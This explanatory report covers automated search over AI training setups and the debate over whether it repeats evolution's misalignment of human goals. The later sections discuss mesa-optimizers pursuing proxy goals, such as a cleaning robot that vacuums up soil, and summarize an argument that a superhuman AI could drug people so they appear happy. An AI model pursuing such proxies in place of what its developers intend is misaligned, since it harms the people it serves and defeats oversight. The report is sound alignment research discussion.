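# Automated search over AI architectures and training procedures as an alignment risk

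## How automated search over training setups works

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a learning rule uses data, or attempts at a task, to adjust the weights in small steps so that a measure of error (the loss) falls or a measure of success (the reward) rises. Before training starts, someone has to choose how large each step should be, how to lay out the network, which data to use and in what proportions, and what exactly the loss or reward measures. These choices make up the training setup. Researchers have long made them by experience and by trial and error. In automated search, a program does part of this work by trying setups, scoring the resulting models and using the scores to choose what to try next.

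Automated search over training setups uses two nested loops. The inner loop is a single training run, in which the learning rule changes the weights to improve the inner objective, which is that run's loss or reward. The outer loop compares runs and chooses or changes the setup, ranking setups by a separate score called the outer objective.

### The two-level problem

Mathematicians call a problem of this shape bilevel optimization, because one optimization contains the result of another:

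$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} F\big(w^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad w^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{w} G_\theta(w)$$

Here θ is a training setup, Θ is the set of setups the search can choose from, and w is the weights. G is the inner objective, and it has a subscript because the setup can change the objective itself, for instance by adding a penalty on large weights. "Arg min" means "the value that makes the following quantity smallest", so w\*(θ) is the weights that training under θ produces. F is the outer objective, and θ\* is the setup whose trained model scores best on it. According to *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018), the inner objective is usually the error on the training data, and the outer objective is usually the error on separate validation data.

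Real training seldom reaches the exact minimum of G, so the same paper also studies a version in which w\*(θ) is the point the learning rule reaches after a fixed number of steps. In what follows, w\*(θ) is better read this way.

As a small example, suppose a model predicts a taxi fare as w times the distance in kilometres, where w is its only weight. The training data contain one trip of 1 km for 3 euros, and the validation data contain another trip of 1 km for 2 euros. The loss is the squared error, which is (w − 3)² in training and (w − 2)² in validation. Training starts at w = 0 and takes two steps of gradient descent, the standard learning rule, which moves w against the slope of the training loss. Each step replaces w with w − θ · 2(w − 3), where the learning rate θ sets the size of the move. The outer loop tries three learning rates.

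| Learning rate θ | w after step 1 | w after step 2 | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 3.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The outer loop picks 0.2. Training alone would have favoured 0.5, which fits the training trip perfectly and the other trip worst. At no point did the outer loop change w. It read one number per run, the last column, and everything it "did" to the weight it did by way of the learning rate. (Had training run on for hundreds of steps, all three rates would have ended at w = 3, and there would have been nothing to choose between them.)

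Weights and settings are optimized at two separate levels because some settings can't usefully be chosen by minimizing the training loss. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a penalty that restrains a model's complexity. If the penalty's strength were chosen to minimize the training loss, the result would always be the weakest strength available, whatever the data, and the penalty would lose its purpose. The strength has to be chosen using a score from outside the training run. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) points out that the inner level depends on what the outer level has set and cannot change it during training.

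The outer score can be nearly anything measurable. Gradient descent needs a loss with a usable slope, but most outer loops need only a score. When DeepMind tuned AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, a second program adjusted the settings based on how often AlphaGo beat a version of itself with fixed baseline settings, without needing a formula linking settings to wins. Other outer objectives in the 2024 survey by Franceschi and colleagues include a model's memory use and response time. According to the survey, once a search has used the validation data to pick a setup, those data no longer give a fair estimate of how well the chosen model works, so a third dataset is needed. For this reason, the loss of 0.01 in the taxi example makes the model look better than it is.

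### Kinds of outer loop

Hyperparameter search is the simplest kind of automated search. Hyperparameters are settings that the learning algorithm does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Random search draws settings at random, trains a model under each and keeps the best. Bayesian optimization fits a fast statistical model to the scores so far, predicts how untried settings would do, and next tries a setting whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain. Hyperband starts many runs with little compute and drops the poor ones early. The same tools can choose what a model learns from, and *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) uses both random search and Hyperband as baselines for setting the proportions of a training-data mix. None of these methods changes a model's weights directly. They act only after a run ends, or at a few checkpoints where they can only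 stop the run or let it continue.

Neural architecture search looks for the layout of the network, typically a graph of operations. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) uses the same bilevel formula as above, with an architecture in place of θ. Early methods sampled an architecture, trained it from scratch and used its validation accuracy to guide the next sample, so they too acted between runs and did not change the weights directly. Later "one-shot" methods avoid most of that training by building a single large network, the supernet, that contains every candidate. One well-known example, DARTS, gives each candidate operation a numerical strength, then alternates between adjusting the strengths slightly to lower the validation loss and adjusting the weights slightly to lower the training loss. Its outer loop thus acts at every step, but still changes only the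 strengths. At the end, DARTS keeps the strongest operation at each place in the graph and retrains the resulting network from scratch.

Because the weights are shared, the search ranks architectures by how they perform inside the supernet, and that ranking may differ from the one they would get if trained separately. White and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. They also describe variants that merge the two levels by training the strengths as ordinary weights, and that generalize better as a result. Merging the levels can therefore work for an architecture, even though it fails for a complexity penalty, so the engineer partly decides what counts as setup and what counts as weights.

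Population-based training, or PBT, is the method in which the outer loop does handle weights. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train many models side by side, each with its own hyperparameters, and repeat a cycle with five parts:

1. *Step.* Each model trains by gradient descent under its current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval.* The system scores each model on the outer objective, for example its average reward over the last ten episodes of a game.
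3. *Ready.* A model that has trained long enough since its last change becomes eligible for the next two parts.
4. *Exploit.* If an eligible model is in the bottom 20% of the population, the system overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random model from the top 20%.
5. *Explore.* The system multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training goes on from the copied weights.

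The copying rule and the factors vary between experiments. Some compare a model with one other model chosen at random instead of ranking the whole population, and one uses factors of 2.0 and 0.5. In the machine translation experiment, models trained for 400,000 steps, and the outer loop could act on each one every 2,000 steps, or about 200 times per run. The outer loop copies all of a model's weights without editing them, so every change to an individual weight still comes from gradient descent. But it selects which weights are kept, so the final model descends from models selected earlier in the run.

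A toy problem from the same paper shows how much that matters. The true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), where a and b are two weights that both start at 0.9. Gradient descent cannot use this score, so it optimizes a substitute in which hyperparameters set how much each weight counts. Of the two models, one starts with a substitute that ignores b and the other with one that ignores a. Trained separately, each model brings one weight to its best value, 0, but leaves the other at 0.9 and ends with a score of about 0.4. When the weaker model instead copies the stronger every four steps and then slightly alters its hyperparameters, the pair reaches the best possible score, 1.2. Copying accounts for most of the gain. The outer loop thus improves the models on a measure that neither inner objective contained.

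However, PBT evaluates models partway through training, and a change that improves a model's score now may hurt it later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Good hand-made schedules keep it high for much of the run before lowering it. But when PBT selects on current validation accuracy, it can end up with a worse schedule and a worse final model.

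Meta-learning, or learning to learn, usually spreads the outer loop over many tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as optimizing over the examples of one task and the outer loop as optimizing over a set of tasks. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot cook that practises in many kitchens, instead of mastering one, so that it can quickly find its way around a new one. The inner loop covers one "lifetime" in one kitchen, and the outer loop typically updates after one or more lifetimes. Whether the outer loop changes the robot's weights depends on the method. In some methods, it learns the starting weights for each inner run and doesn't change them once the run begins.

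In another variety, the terms apply one level lower. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "outer loop" for the ordinary training of all the weights of a recurrent network, a network that carries information forward from one moment to the next. Under this report's definitions, that is just a training run. The paper's "inner loop" is the learning that the trained network does through its temporary internal activity, and this learning can continue with the weights frozen.

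A learned optimizer is an update rule produced by training or search. In the taxi example, a person wrote the rule and the search supplied one number in it. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the hand-written rule with a small neural network of about a thousand parameters. For each weight of the model being trained, the network takes the current slope of the loss, the weight's value and a few running averages as input, and outputs the change to make. The outer loop adjusts this network's parameters, so it indirectly affects every update to the model's weights.

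A follow-up paper by Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trains such a rule on around 6,000 tasks. Its outer loop makes randomly altered versions of the rule, uses each to train models for a few hundred steps (240 to 360 at first), and shifts the rule toward the versions that gave lower validation loss. The researchers split each dataset into four parts: one for training the model, one for computing a loss that the rule can use as input during training, one for improving the rule, and one for testing the finished rule. Like PBT, this method can favor short-term gains because it scores short stretches of training. In Metz and colleagues' 2019 experiments, an outer loop that started from a nearly ideal learning rate moved it away from the ideal when scoring very short stretches.

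Search can also change the reward function. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, list auxiliary rewards among the things an outer loop can adjust, along with hyperparameters, starting weights, architectures and learning rules. In one system described in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an inner loop trains a set of skills while the outer loop rewrites the reward for each skill, and with it the subgoal that the skill serves. In the Atari experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, PBT did this in a limited way by tuning the weight given to an extra, internally generated reward. A search of this kind can act between runs or many times within one, and it need not change the weights. It differs from other searches because it produces the inner objective, which leaves the outer objective as the only one that people wrote themselves.

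The last kind replaces the search algorithm with an automated researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and judges machine-learning experiments. The methods above pick from a list or space that people defined beforehand. An agent that writes code can change anything that stays fixed during a run, including parts that nobody thought to list, and it can choose its next experiment by reasoning about the last one. The agent largely decides how often it acts. It normally starts runs and reads results without altering weights directly, though this depends on the access its developers grant.

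### Two confusions of wording

The words "inner" and "outer" have a second meaning in AI safety, which does not correspond to the inner and outer loops of a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways training can miss its target. Outer alignment is the problem of getting the specified loss or reward to match what the developers want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model that pursues an objective of its own to pursue the specified one. The paper illustrates inner alignment with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to red things, and nobody could tell which during training. The two objectives would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors.

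A training run with no outer loop can fail in both ways. An outer loop adds a second written objective, which can also be a poor statement of what the developers want and can conflict with the first.

The term "learned optimizer" causes similar confusion. Metz and colleagues use it for an update rule that changes another model's weights during training. The trained model may or may not search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't count, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. The title of their 2019 paper uses "learned optimization" to mean mesa-optimization, and the text expressly sets aside optimizers that a search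 over learning procedures was designed to find. The two ideas come closest in the recurrent networks described above, which learn with their weights frozen. Hubinger and colleagues thought research on these networks was closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other research at the time.

Both alignment problems already exist when people choose every setting by hand. An outer loop adds selection based on results but, except in PBT and some forms of meta-learning, leaves the weights to be determined by training within each run. *Evolving Reservoirs for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares its outer loop to evolution and its inner loop to an organism's development. If the comparison is sound, it isn't obviously reassuring, because human aims only loosely match what natural selection favoured. Does selecting training setups carry a risk that training the weights does not?

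## The case that choosing training setups repeats evolution's failure

The argument starts with human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, whether through an organism's own offspring or through the help it gives to others who carry the same genes. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. Selection for fitness shaped genomes that build learning brains, but the people with those brains came to want other things. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) uses the example of sugar. In prehistoric times, people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection produced people who enjoy a sweet taste. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy, and contraception, which lets people have sex without conceiving.

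In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, described the creature one might have expected evolution to produce instead of humans. It would have sex only to reproduce, and it would eat because it had worked out that reproduction requires food. It would give up candy once candy hurt its chances of passing on its genes. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden, and then kill herself. Humans are nothing like this, although evolution selected only for copies of genes.

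Evolution can be compared to the two loops of an automated search, with the genome as the training setup and a lifetime as a training run. Innate pleasures and pains correspond to the inner objective, and gene copies to the outer one. In this analogy, sweetness and sex are proxy goals because they were correlated with gene copying during selection but are distinct from it.

### Six features of evolution

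Those who expect AI to repeat this pattern, and some who don't, point to six features that made evolution a poor aligner.

1. *It scores outcomes and not reasons.* A mother who feeds her children out of love leaves as many descendants as one who feeds them after a calculation about gene frequencies, so selection has no way to favour the calculation. Hubinger and colleagues give an artificial example. A button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and an agent earns reward when the lamp is lit. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will behave identically, and a process that looks only at behaviour may keep either. The delay does reveal that the reward comes from the lamp, but selection on behaviour makes no use of that clue.

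2. *It passes on little information per generation.* The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which makes 2 bits per letter and about 750 megabytes in all, much of it repetitive. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, selection on our ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation. Whatever it built into the brain had to be cheap to specify. Early humans did better if they looked like good friends, for instance, and genes for being a real friend are a shorter recipe for that than a complete guide to faking it.

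3. *Most of the learning happens inside the lifetime, on innate rewards.* Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, who uses the point against the comparison with AI, estimates that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps. The genome supplies the rewards and a rough layout, and experience does the rest, so adult values depend on things that selection never set. Another supplement to the book, *Human Values Are Contingent*, adds culture to these influences. It also notes how much people differ in their values, which would be a bad sign if selection were an engineer trying to get one result reliably.

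4. *The outer objective appears nowhere inside the learner.* No human sense detects gene copies, and early humans could not have inferred from what they saw that DNA existed. To care about fitness directly, they would have needed an inborn model of it and a great deal of computation. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, a child would have to realise that stubbing its toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain does the same job at once. Selection in effect worked out in advance which things tend to help, and built brains that pursue those things.

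5. *Nothing corrects the learner midway.* Someone who develops a taste that does nothing for their genes simply keeps it. Selection responds only through who leaves descendants, and its response arrives generations later, as newborns with slightly different innate rewards. It can't withdraw a misplaced reward from a living brain or arrange an experience that would undo a bad habit.

6. *The environment later changes.* Sweetness tracked calories until people made sweeteners. Yudkowsky stresses the timing in his essay *AGI Ruin*, in a passage that Kaj Sotala quotes in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Farming did not break the link between human goals and fitness at once. It broke late, when a burst of new technology, contraception included, overturned many old conditions together and much faster than selection could respond. Soares made a similar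 point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he described a gap that was small under training conditions and became large after a technological upgrade.

### How the comparison reaches AI

Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a search process that produced organisms that also search. In their account, plants carry out responses that selection tuned in advance, while humans plan and so can do things selection never tested, such as building computers or deciding against having children. If training produced a neural network that searches in this way, the network would be a mesa-optimizer.

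Why would a search produce a searcher at all, when it could produce good responses directly? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Building a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the remainder over all the situations. Each situation then receives

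$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that a model capable of 10 bits of search uses up 200 of it. With 10 situations, ready-made responses get 1,000/10 = 100 bits each, while the searching model gets 800/10 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, the ready-made responses get 10 bits each and the searching model gets 18. The two are equal at 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their mathematical model rests on questionable assumptions, but it is plausible that building something that can work out its own answers becomes more advantageous as the world becomes more varied.

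A searching model needs something to search for, and training influences that only through behaviour. With w for the weights and π for the behaviour they produce, Hubinger and colleagues' formula is

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_w)\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid w)\big]$$

This has the same two-level structure as the formula for choosing a training setup, one level further down. The upper level is ordinary training on the objective that people specified, O_base, and the lower level is the trained model's own planning for its objective, O_mesa. The upper expression contains the behaviour but not O_mesa, so any O_mesa that leads to good behaviour during training will score well, and there are many of these in a complicated environment. Proxies for O_base also tend to be simpler to store and quicker to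 compute with than O_base itself, so Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour them, at least at first.

This argument depends little on evolution. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Their case rests on the claims about behaviour, simplicity and computation, which could be true or false of neural networks regardless of how humans evolved.

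Yudkowsky and Soares rely more heavily on evolution. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would by default destroy humanity, and its fourth chapter uses evolution to explain why training an AI to act friendly would not make it friendly. In AI Frontiers' summary, the chapter argues that developers cannot install a desire to help people and can only train on outward signs of helpfulness, such as human approval. An AI with more power over its surroundings than it had in training might then drug people so that they express happiness, or satisfy some odd internal preference that is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

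In the book, this is mainly an argument about gradient descent on weights. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical response, calls it the book's primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. Yudkowsky and Soares know that natural selection and gradient descent differ. *Deep Differences* says that selection tunes a small genome while gradient descent tunes every parameter directly, and that gradient descent can learn far more from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes in genes in a thousand generations. In their view, both processes still "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", which is the first of the six features.

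They then argue that this difference makes the outlook worse. The genome could hold little information, so natural selection had to use shortcuts, some of them kind, like real friendship and a real concern for honesty. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it needs such shortcuts less. *Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar guess about sympathy. Our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as models of other people's, and this pretence affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI starts without a humanlike body or brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch.

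This complicates the idea that methods are more dangerous the more they resemble evolution. A narrow channel produces proxies, but some of the proxies it produced in humans are ones people now hope AI will have.

### Why the fit is closer for training setups

Gradient descent on weights is an awkward match for natural selection because it has no genome. It edits the network itself, which is more like adjusting the connections in an adult brain than choosing the genes that grow one. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 asks why people compare the two so often when they optimize over different things. Natural selection works on the brain's architecture, its starting state and the way it learns. A reply to the post suggests that, for the design of minds, evolution would be like "gradient descent over the hyperparameters".

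An outer loop over training setups supplies the missing level, because it selects something comparatively small, the setup, which then shapes a large network through a long stretch of learning. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this in one case. They write that DNA acts as an "information funnel", which pushes selection towards compressed designs and so perhaps towards brains that search. Deep learning has no such funnel, they write, because it selects weights directly. But they add that one might reappear in meta-learning over architectures, because the meta-learner has to find a single policy for creating architectures that can solve every problem it faces. *Deep Differences* notes that selection tries out whole alternative ways of constructing an organism, while gradient descent fills in a fixed skeleton. An architecture search resembles selection in this respect because it tries out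 different skeletons, though the paper does not draw this conclusion.

If evolution failed because of its two-level structure, a process that restores that structure should repeat more of the failure. How much more depends on what the outer loop selects. The table compares ordinary training, in which people choose the setup by hand, with two kinds of simple search that score each run after it finishes.

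| Feature of evolution | Training weights only | Architecture search | Search over reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores outcomes and not reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little information per round | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most learning inside the run, on rewards the outer process supplied | No | Half: people supply the loss | Yes |
| Outer objective absent from the learner's training | No | Mostly no | Yes, unless people add it to the reward |
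| No correction midway | No | Half: the loss corrects, the search does not | Yes |
| Environment later changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The architecture search's outer loop gets one score per trained network, and choosing the best of 1,024 candidates supplies at most 10 bits of information, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Nearly everything the network learns comes from the training run itself. This resembles evolution, except that people write the loss, and they usually make it the same measure as the outer objective, computed on different data. The human equivalent would be an inborn sense that detected copies of our genes and rewarded us for each one. The search never intervenes during a run, but gradient descent adjusts the weights at every step to reduce a loss that closely matches the search's objective. The exception is any part of the outer score that the loss leaves out. If the search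 also rewards fast responses, for example, nothing in the run trains the network to be fast.

Architecture can still influence what a network ends up pursuing. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to arise more easily in networks with memory. They also expect pressure towards algorithms with short descriptions to favour mesa-optimizers, and pressure towards less computation to disfavour them. But they think this second pressure would make any that do arise more likely to pursue proxies, because proxies save computing time. A search that penalizes model size and response time, for ordinary engineering reasons, would apply both kinds of pressure. All this is conjecture, as the researchers argued from theory in their 2019 paper and tested none of it.

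A search over reward functions comes much closer to evolution. The outer loop writes the rewards, as natural selection did when it produced hunger and pain, and the learner never sees the score used to choose them. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, but in a home with potted plants, the robot vacuums up the soil. In their example the robot acquires this goal by accident, but a reward search could select for it. Suppose the search ranks reward functions by how clean the floors are at the end of a run of fixed length. A robot rewarded for each gram of dust gets feedback throughout the run, rather than only at the end as it would if rewarded for a clean floor, so it learns faster and cleans better in the time allowed. If the test homes have no plants, the dust reward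 scores higher and the search picks it.

A developer can at least read the dust reward in the code, whereas no one could read a hominid's goals from its genome. But the robot may still learn a goal that differs from that reward, such as emptying whatever looks like soil. In ordinary training, the model's goal can differ from the specified objective. A reward search adds a second possible gap, because the reward itself can differ from the outer score.

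The comparison with evolution is weaker when the outer loop acts during a training run. A search that rewrites the reward many times within one run can withdraw a reward that has started to mislead. Population-based training passes on learned weights as well as settings, whereas no animal inherits its parent's trained brain. Reward search between runs is therefore the strongest case for the worry, and it has all six features. However, Pope and Steven Byrnes, who both reject the comparison for AI as developers build it today, say that developers don't use anything like this kind of search on systems that matter.

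Dan Hendrycks has made a different evolutionary argument, that competition among AI systems to survive and spread will amount to natural selection and so favour selfish systems. The argument here doesn't require systems to have a drive to spread. The problem arises because an automated search selects systems only indirectly, by choosing the setups that train them.

### Whether fitness was ever an objective

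The comparison depends on the assumption that evolution optimized humans for fitness and failed. Sotala denies that evolution optimized for fitness at all, and supports this with a calculation about moths. A breeder who prefers pale moths has 100 moths, and one gene has a pale version and a dark version. Of these moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder decides that all of the first group, three-quarters of the second, and half of the third are pale enough to breed. That makes 80 moths, and each contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, which gives it a fitness of 45. The dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

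The breeder was optimizing for paleness rather than fitness, and the two numbers measure how strongly the breeder preferred pale moths. Someone who preferred dark moths would have given the dark version the higher number. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting, but what they select for keeps changing. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then spread, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that evolve trunks shade out their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and all bear less fruit than the bushes did.

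Philosophers of biology have debated a similar question. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness and concludes that under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution does not need the term. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes two camps that have coexisted for decades, one defining selection by differences in fitness and the other by a causal relation that involves a trait.

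Sotala draws an optimistic lesson. If selection favoured particular traits, such as caring for one's children, then the fair test is whether people still care for their children, and most do. On this view, even contraception is less of a break with the past, because foragers have always had smaller families than farmers, and people limited their numbers by infanticide and neglect long before the pill. Developers can also hold their selection criterion constant, which evolution never did, so an AI should pursue what they select for more reliably than humans pursue fitness.

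A commenter under Sotala's post accepts most of the biology but rejects the lesson drawn from it. The commenter argues that dark moths spread in sooty cities because darkness helped them survive and reproduce. If survival and reproduction explain every switch from pale to dark and back, it makes more sense to say that evolution optimizes for them than for any colour. With a breeder, the causation runs the other way, and moths succeed because the breeder prefers their colour. More importantly, the argument about AI doesn't need a single fixed objective. It needs only drives that spread because of their effects, and a later world in which the same drives have different effects. That matters most for abstract drives such as curiosity or altruism, because individuals must work out for themselves how to act on them, which can suddenly lead to behaviour that no one has seen before.

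Sotala accepts the argument in that form but rejects a stronger version, in which human history shows that behaviour moves so far from the original goal that it becomes unrecognizable. His position seems fair. Human history shows that selected drives can diverge from the reason they were selected, but it is poor evidence for how far they will diverge. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as a success by evolution's measure, since intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* in effect replies that this would be a low bar for AI. It argues that people regularly trade fitness away for other things they value, and that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would not bring about a particularly good future.

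An automated search has an objective because someone wrote its scoring function, which settles one part of the dispute for such searches. In that respect, the search resembles the moth breeder more than the birds. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue more generally that selection becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. But a constant criterion helps only to the extent that it shapes what the learner pursues. A breeder who selects moths for paleness gets pale moths, and a moth can't pursue its colour or mistake it for something else. A search that selects reward functions for clean floors gets robots that clean floors in the test homes, but what those robots pursue depends on what the reward taught them.

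## The case that engineered search lacks evolution's faults

Quintin Pope accepts that a process built like evolution would misalign what it produces, but he denies that AI developers use such a process. His essay making this argument, published in April 2023, won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Pope was arguing against a prediction called the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread into many new fields and the methods that had kept it well behaved stop working at the same time. Supporters of this prediction use human history as their main precedent. People 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours, yet their descendants went from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

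This precedent combines a claim about how fast human abilities grew with the familiar claim that human aims diverged from genetic fitness. Only the second bears directly on automated search, but Pope attributes both developments to the same peculiarity of evolution.

### Why human abilities jumped

Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. To estimate the loss, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. On those assumptions, one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one.

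Culture let humans keep some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, each generation passes on about 120,000 updates' worth, and Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The figure is rough because it assumes a brain update and an evolutionary step carry about the same amount of information. He thinks the brain's update is probably better, which would widen the gap.

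On this account, human abilities jumped because evolution had been extremely wasteful, so any trick that reduced the waste brought a huge gain. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones that they then delete. Each new leading model does start from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than its predecessor that keeping everything earlier models learned would add comparatively little.

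One critic objects that evolution had found ways to pass on learning long before humans. Animals imitate their parents, pass on hormones and microbes, and leave behind useful structures such as beaver dams. About 10% of neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which suggests a large capacity for copying behaviour. Since so many species could already pass on learning, the critic asks why such a large gain was still available, and suspects that humans stumbled on something more specific. To illustrate, the critic imagines a world in which reciting one particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. In that world, our ancestors could have been well able to pass on 128 bits but not yet have found the right ones.

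Pope replies that the channels other species use are already full. They give each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture lets the amount passed on keep growing. He also says that the waste only has to be one of several necessary causes of the jump, another being not living entirely in water. This defence seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why only humans crossed the threshold, and it's hard to rule out an AI equivalent of a threshold that nobody can explain. The disagreement matters less for alignment, because whatever caused the jump, rewards that had suited the old environment went on training brains in the new one.

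### Pope's three conditions

To get a sharp left turn for the reasons evolution got one, Pope writes, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimizer, with a loss that makes no mention of human values or objectives.
2. Give this inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
3. Let it learn with no supervision, limits or corrections from the outer one.

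He uses "inner optimizer" to mean a learning process like the brain's, not the goals or plans it produces. The AI counterpart is therefore the inner loop, a training run, not a mesa-optimizer. The brain's counterpart to the loss is its mix of rewards and prediction errors, which doesn't refer to gene copies. He thinks meeting these conditions, which he compares to making cars with landmines for hubcaps, would be a bad idea even for a developer who cared only about capabilities.

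Pope concedes that there is a near-total mismatch between genetic fitness and human values, which he calls "an easily predicted consequence" of evolution's two-level optimization. People who use contraception today have new brains that the old rewards trained from birth on new experiences, rather than Stone Age brains moved to a new environment. Human history therefore shows what happens when fixed rewards train a new learner under changed conditions, but in Pope's view it does not show how one trained model will behave when its surroundings change.

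Because of this distinction, the comparison does not apply to ordinary training, but it may still apply to some automated searches. A search picks a setup by its results in test runs, and developers may then use that setup to train a new model, perhaps a larger one on different data. Pope approves of tuning the training process on small models before one large run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If the search has chosen a learning rate, switching to a new model probably has little effect on what the model values. Pope expects that swapping one standard optimizer for another would barely affect how nice a language model is, and he describes architecture choices as "values neutral" in a way that data choices are not. But a reward function chosen on small test runs and then used to train a new model in a different setting is much closer to the human case.

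### Replies to the conditions

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz addresses each condition in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He questions why it matters whether the inner loss mentions human values, since developers are unlikely to hit that target exactly whatever loss they write. He also sees no reason for the word "deliberately", because an inner optimizer has the same effects whether or not anyone intended to create it.

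In the discussion under his essay, Pope made the condition about the loss more precise with an example of a search over reward functions. Suppose a search is meant to find a reward function F that produces models with high scores on some criterion C. It trains a population of models from random weights on the current F, measures them on C, adjusts F and repeats. F might reward doing well on C, or only things that correlate with doing well on C. If it rewards only the correlates, Pope says, developers should expect the correlation to stop holding once new models train on the same F in a new environment.

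This closely resembles the earlier cleaning robot example, where F is grams of dust collected and C is clean floors. So Pope and his opponents agree about what a badly matched search over rewards would do. He thinks developers can avoid the problem because they have more freedom than evolution in what to reward. Evolution could hardly have rewarded fitness itself, so it relied on reward shaping, which gives smaller, earlier rewards for steps that usually lead to the goal. But engineers shape rewards too, and where C is slow or hard to measure, a search may favor an F that leaves it out.

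Mowshowitz asks why the inner process must do billions of times more optimization than the outer one, rather than just be better at whatever matters. Pope answers that he was listing the conditions for repeating the human jump by the same mechanism, not for misalignment in general. This answers the objection, but it means that a search that meets none of the three conditions avoids only evolution's particular route to a sharp left turn and could still misalign its models.

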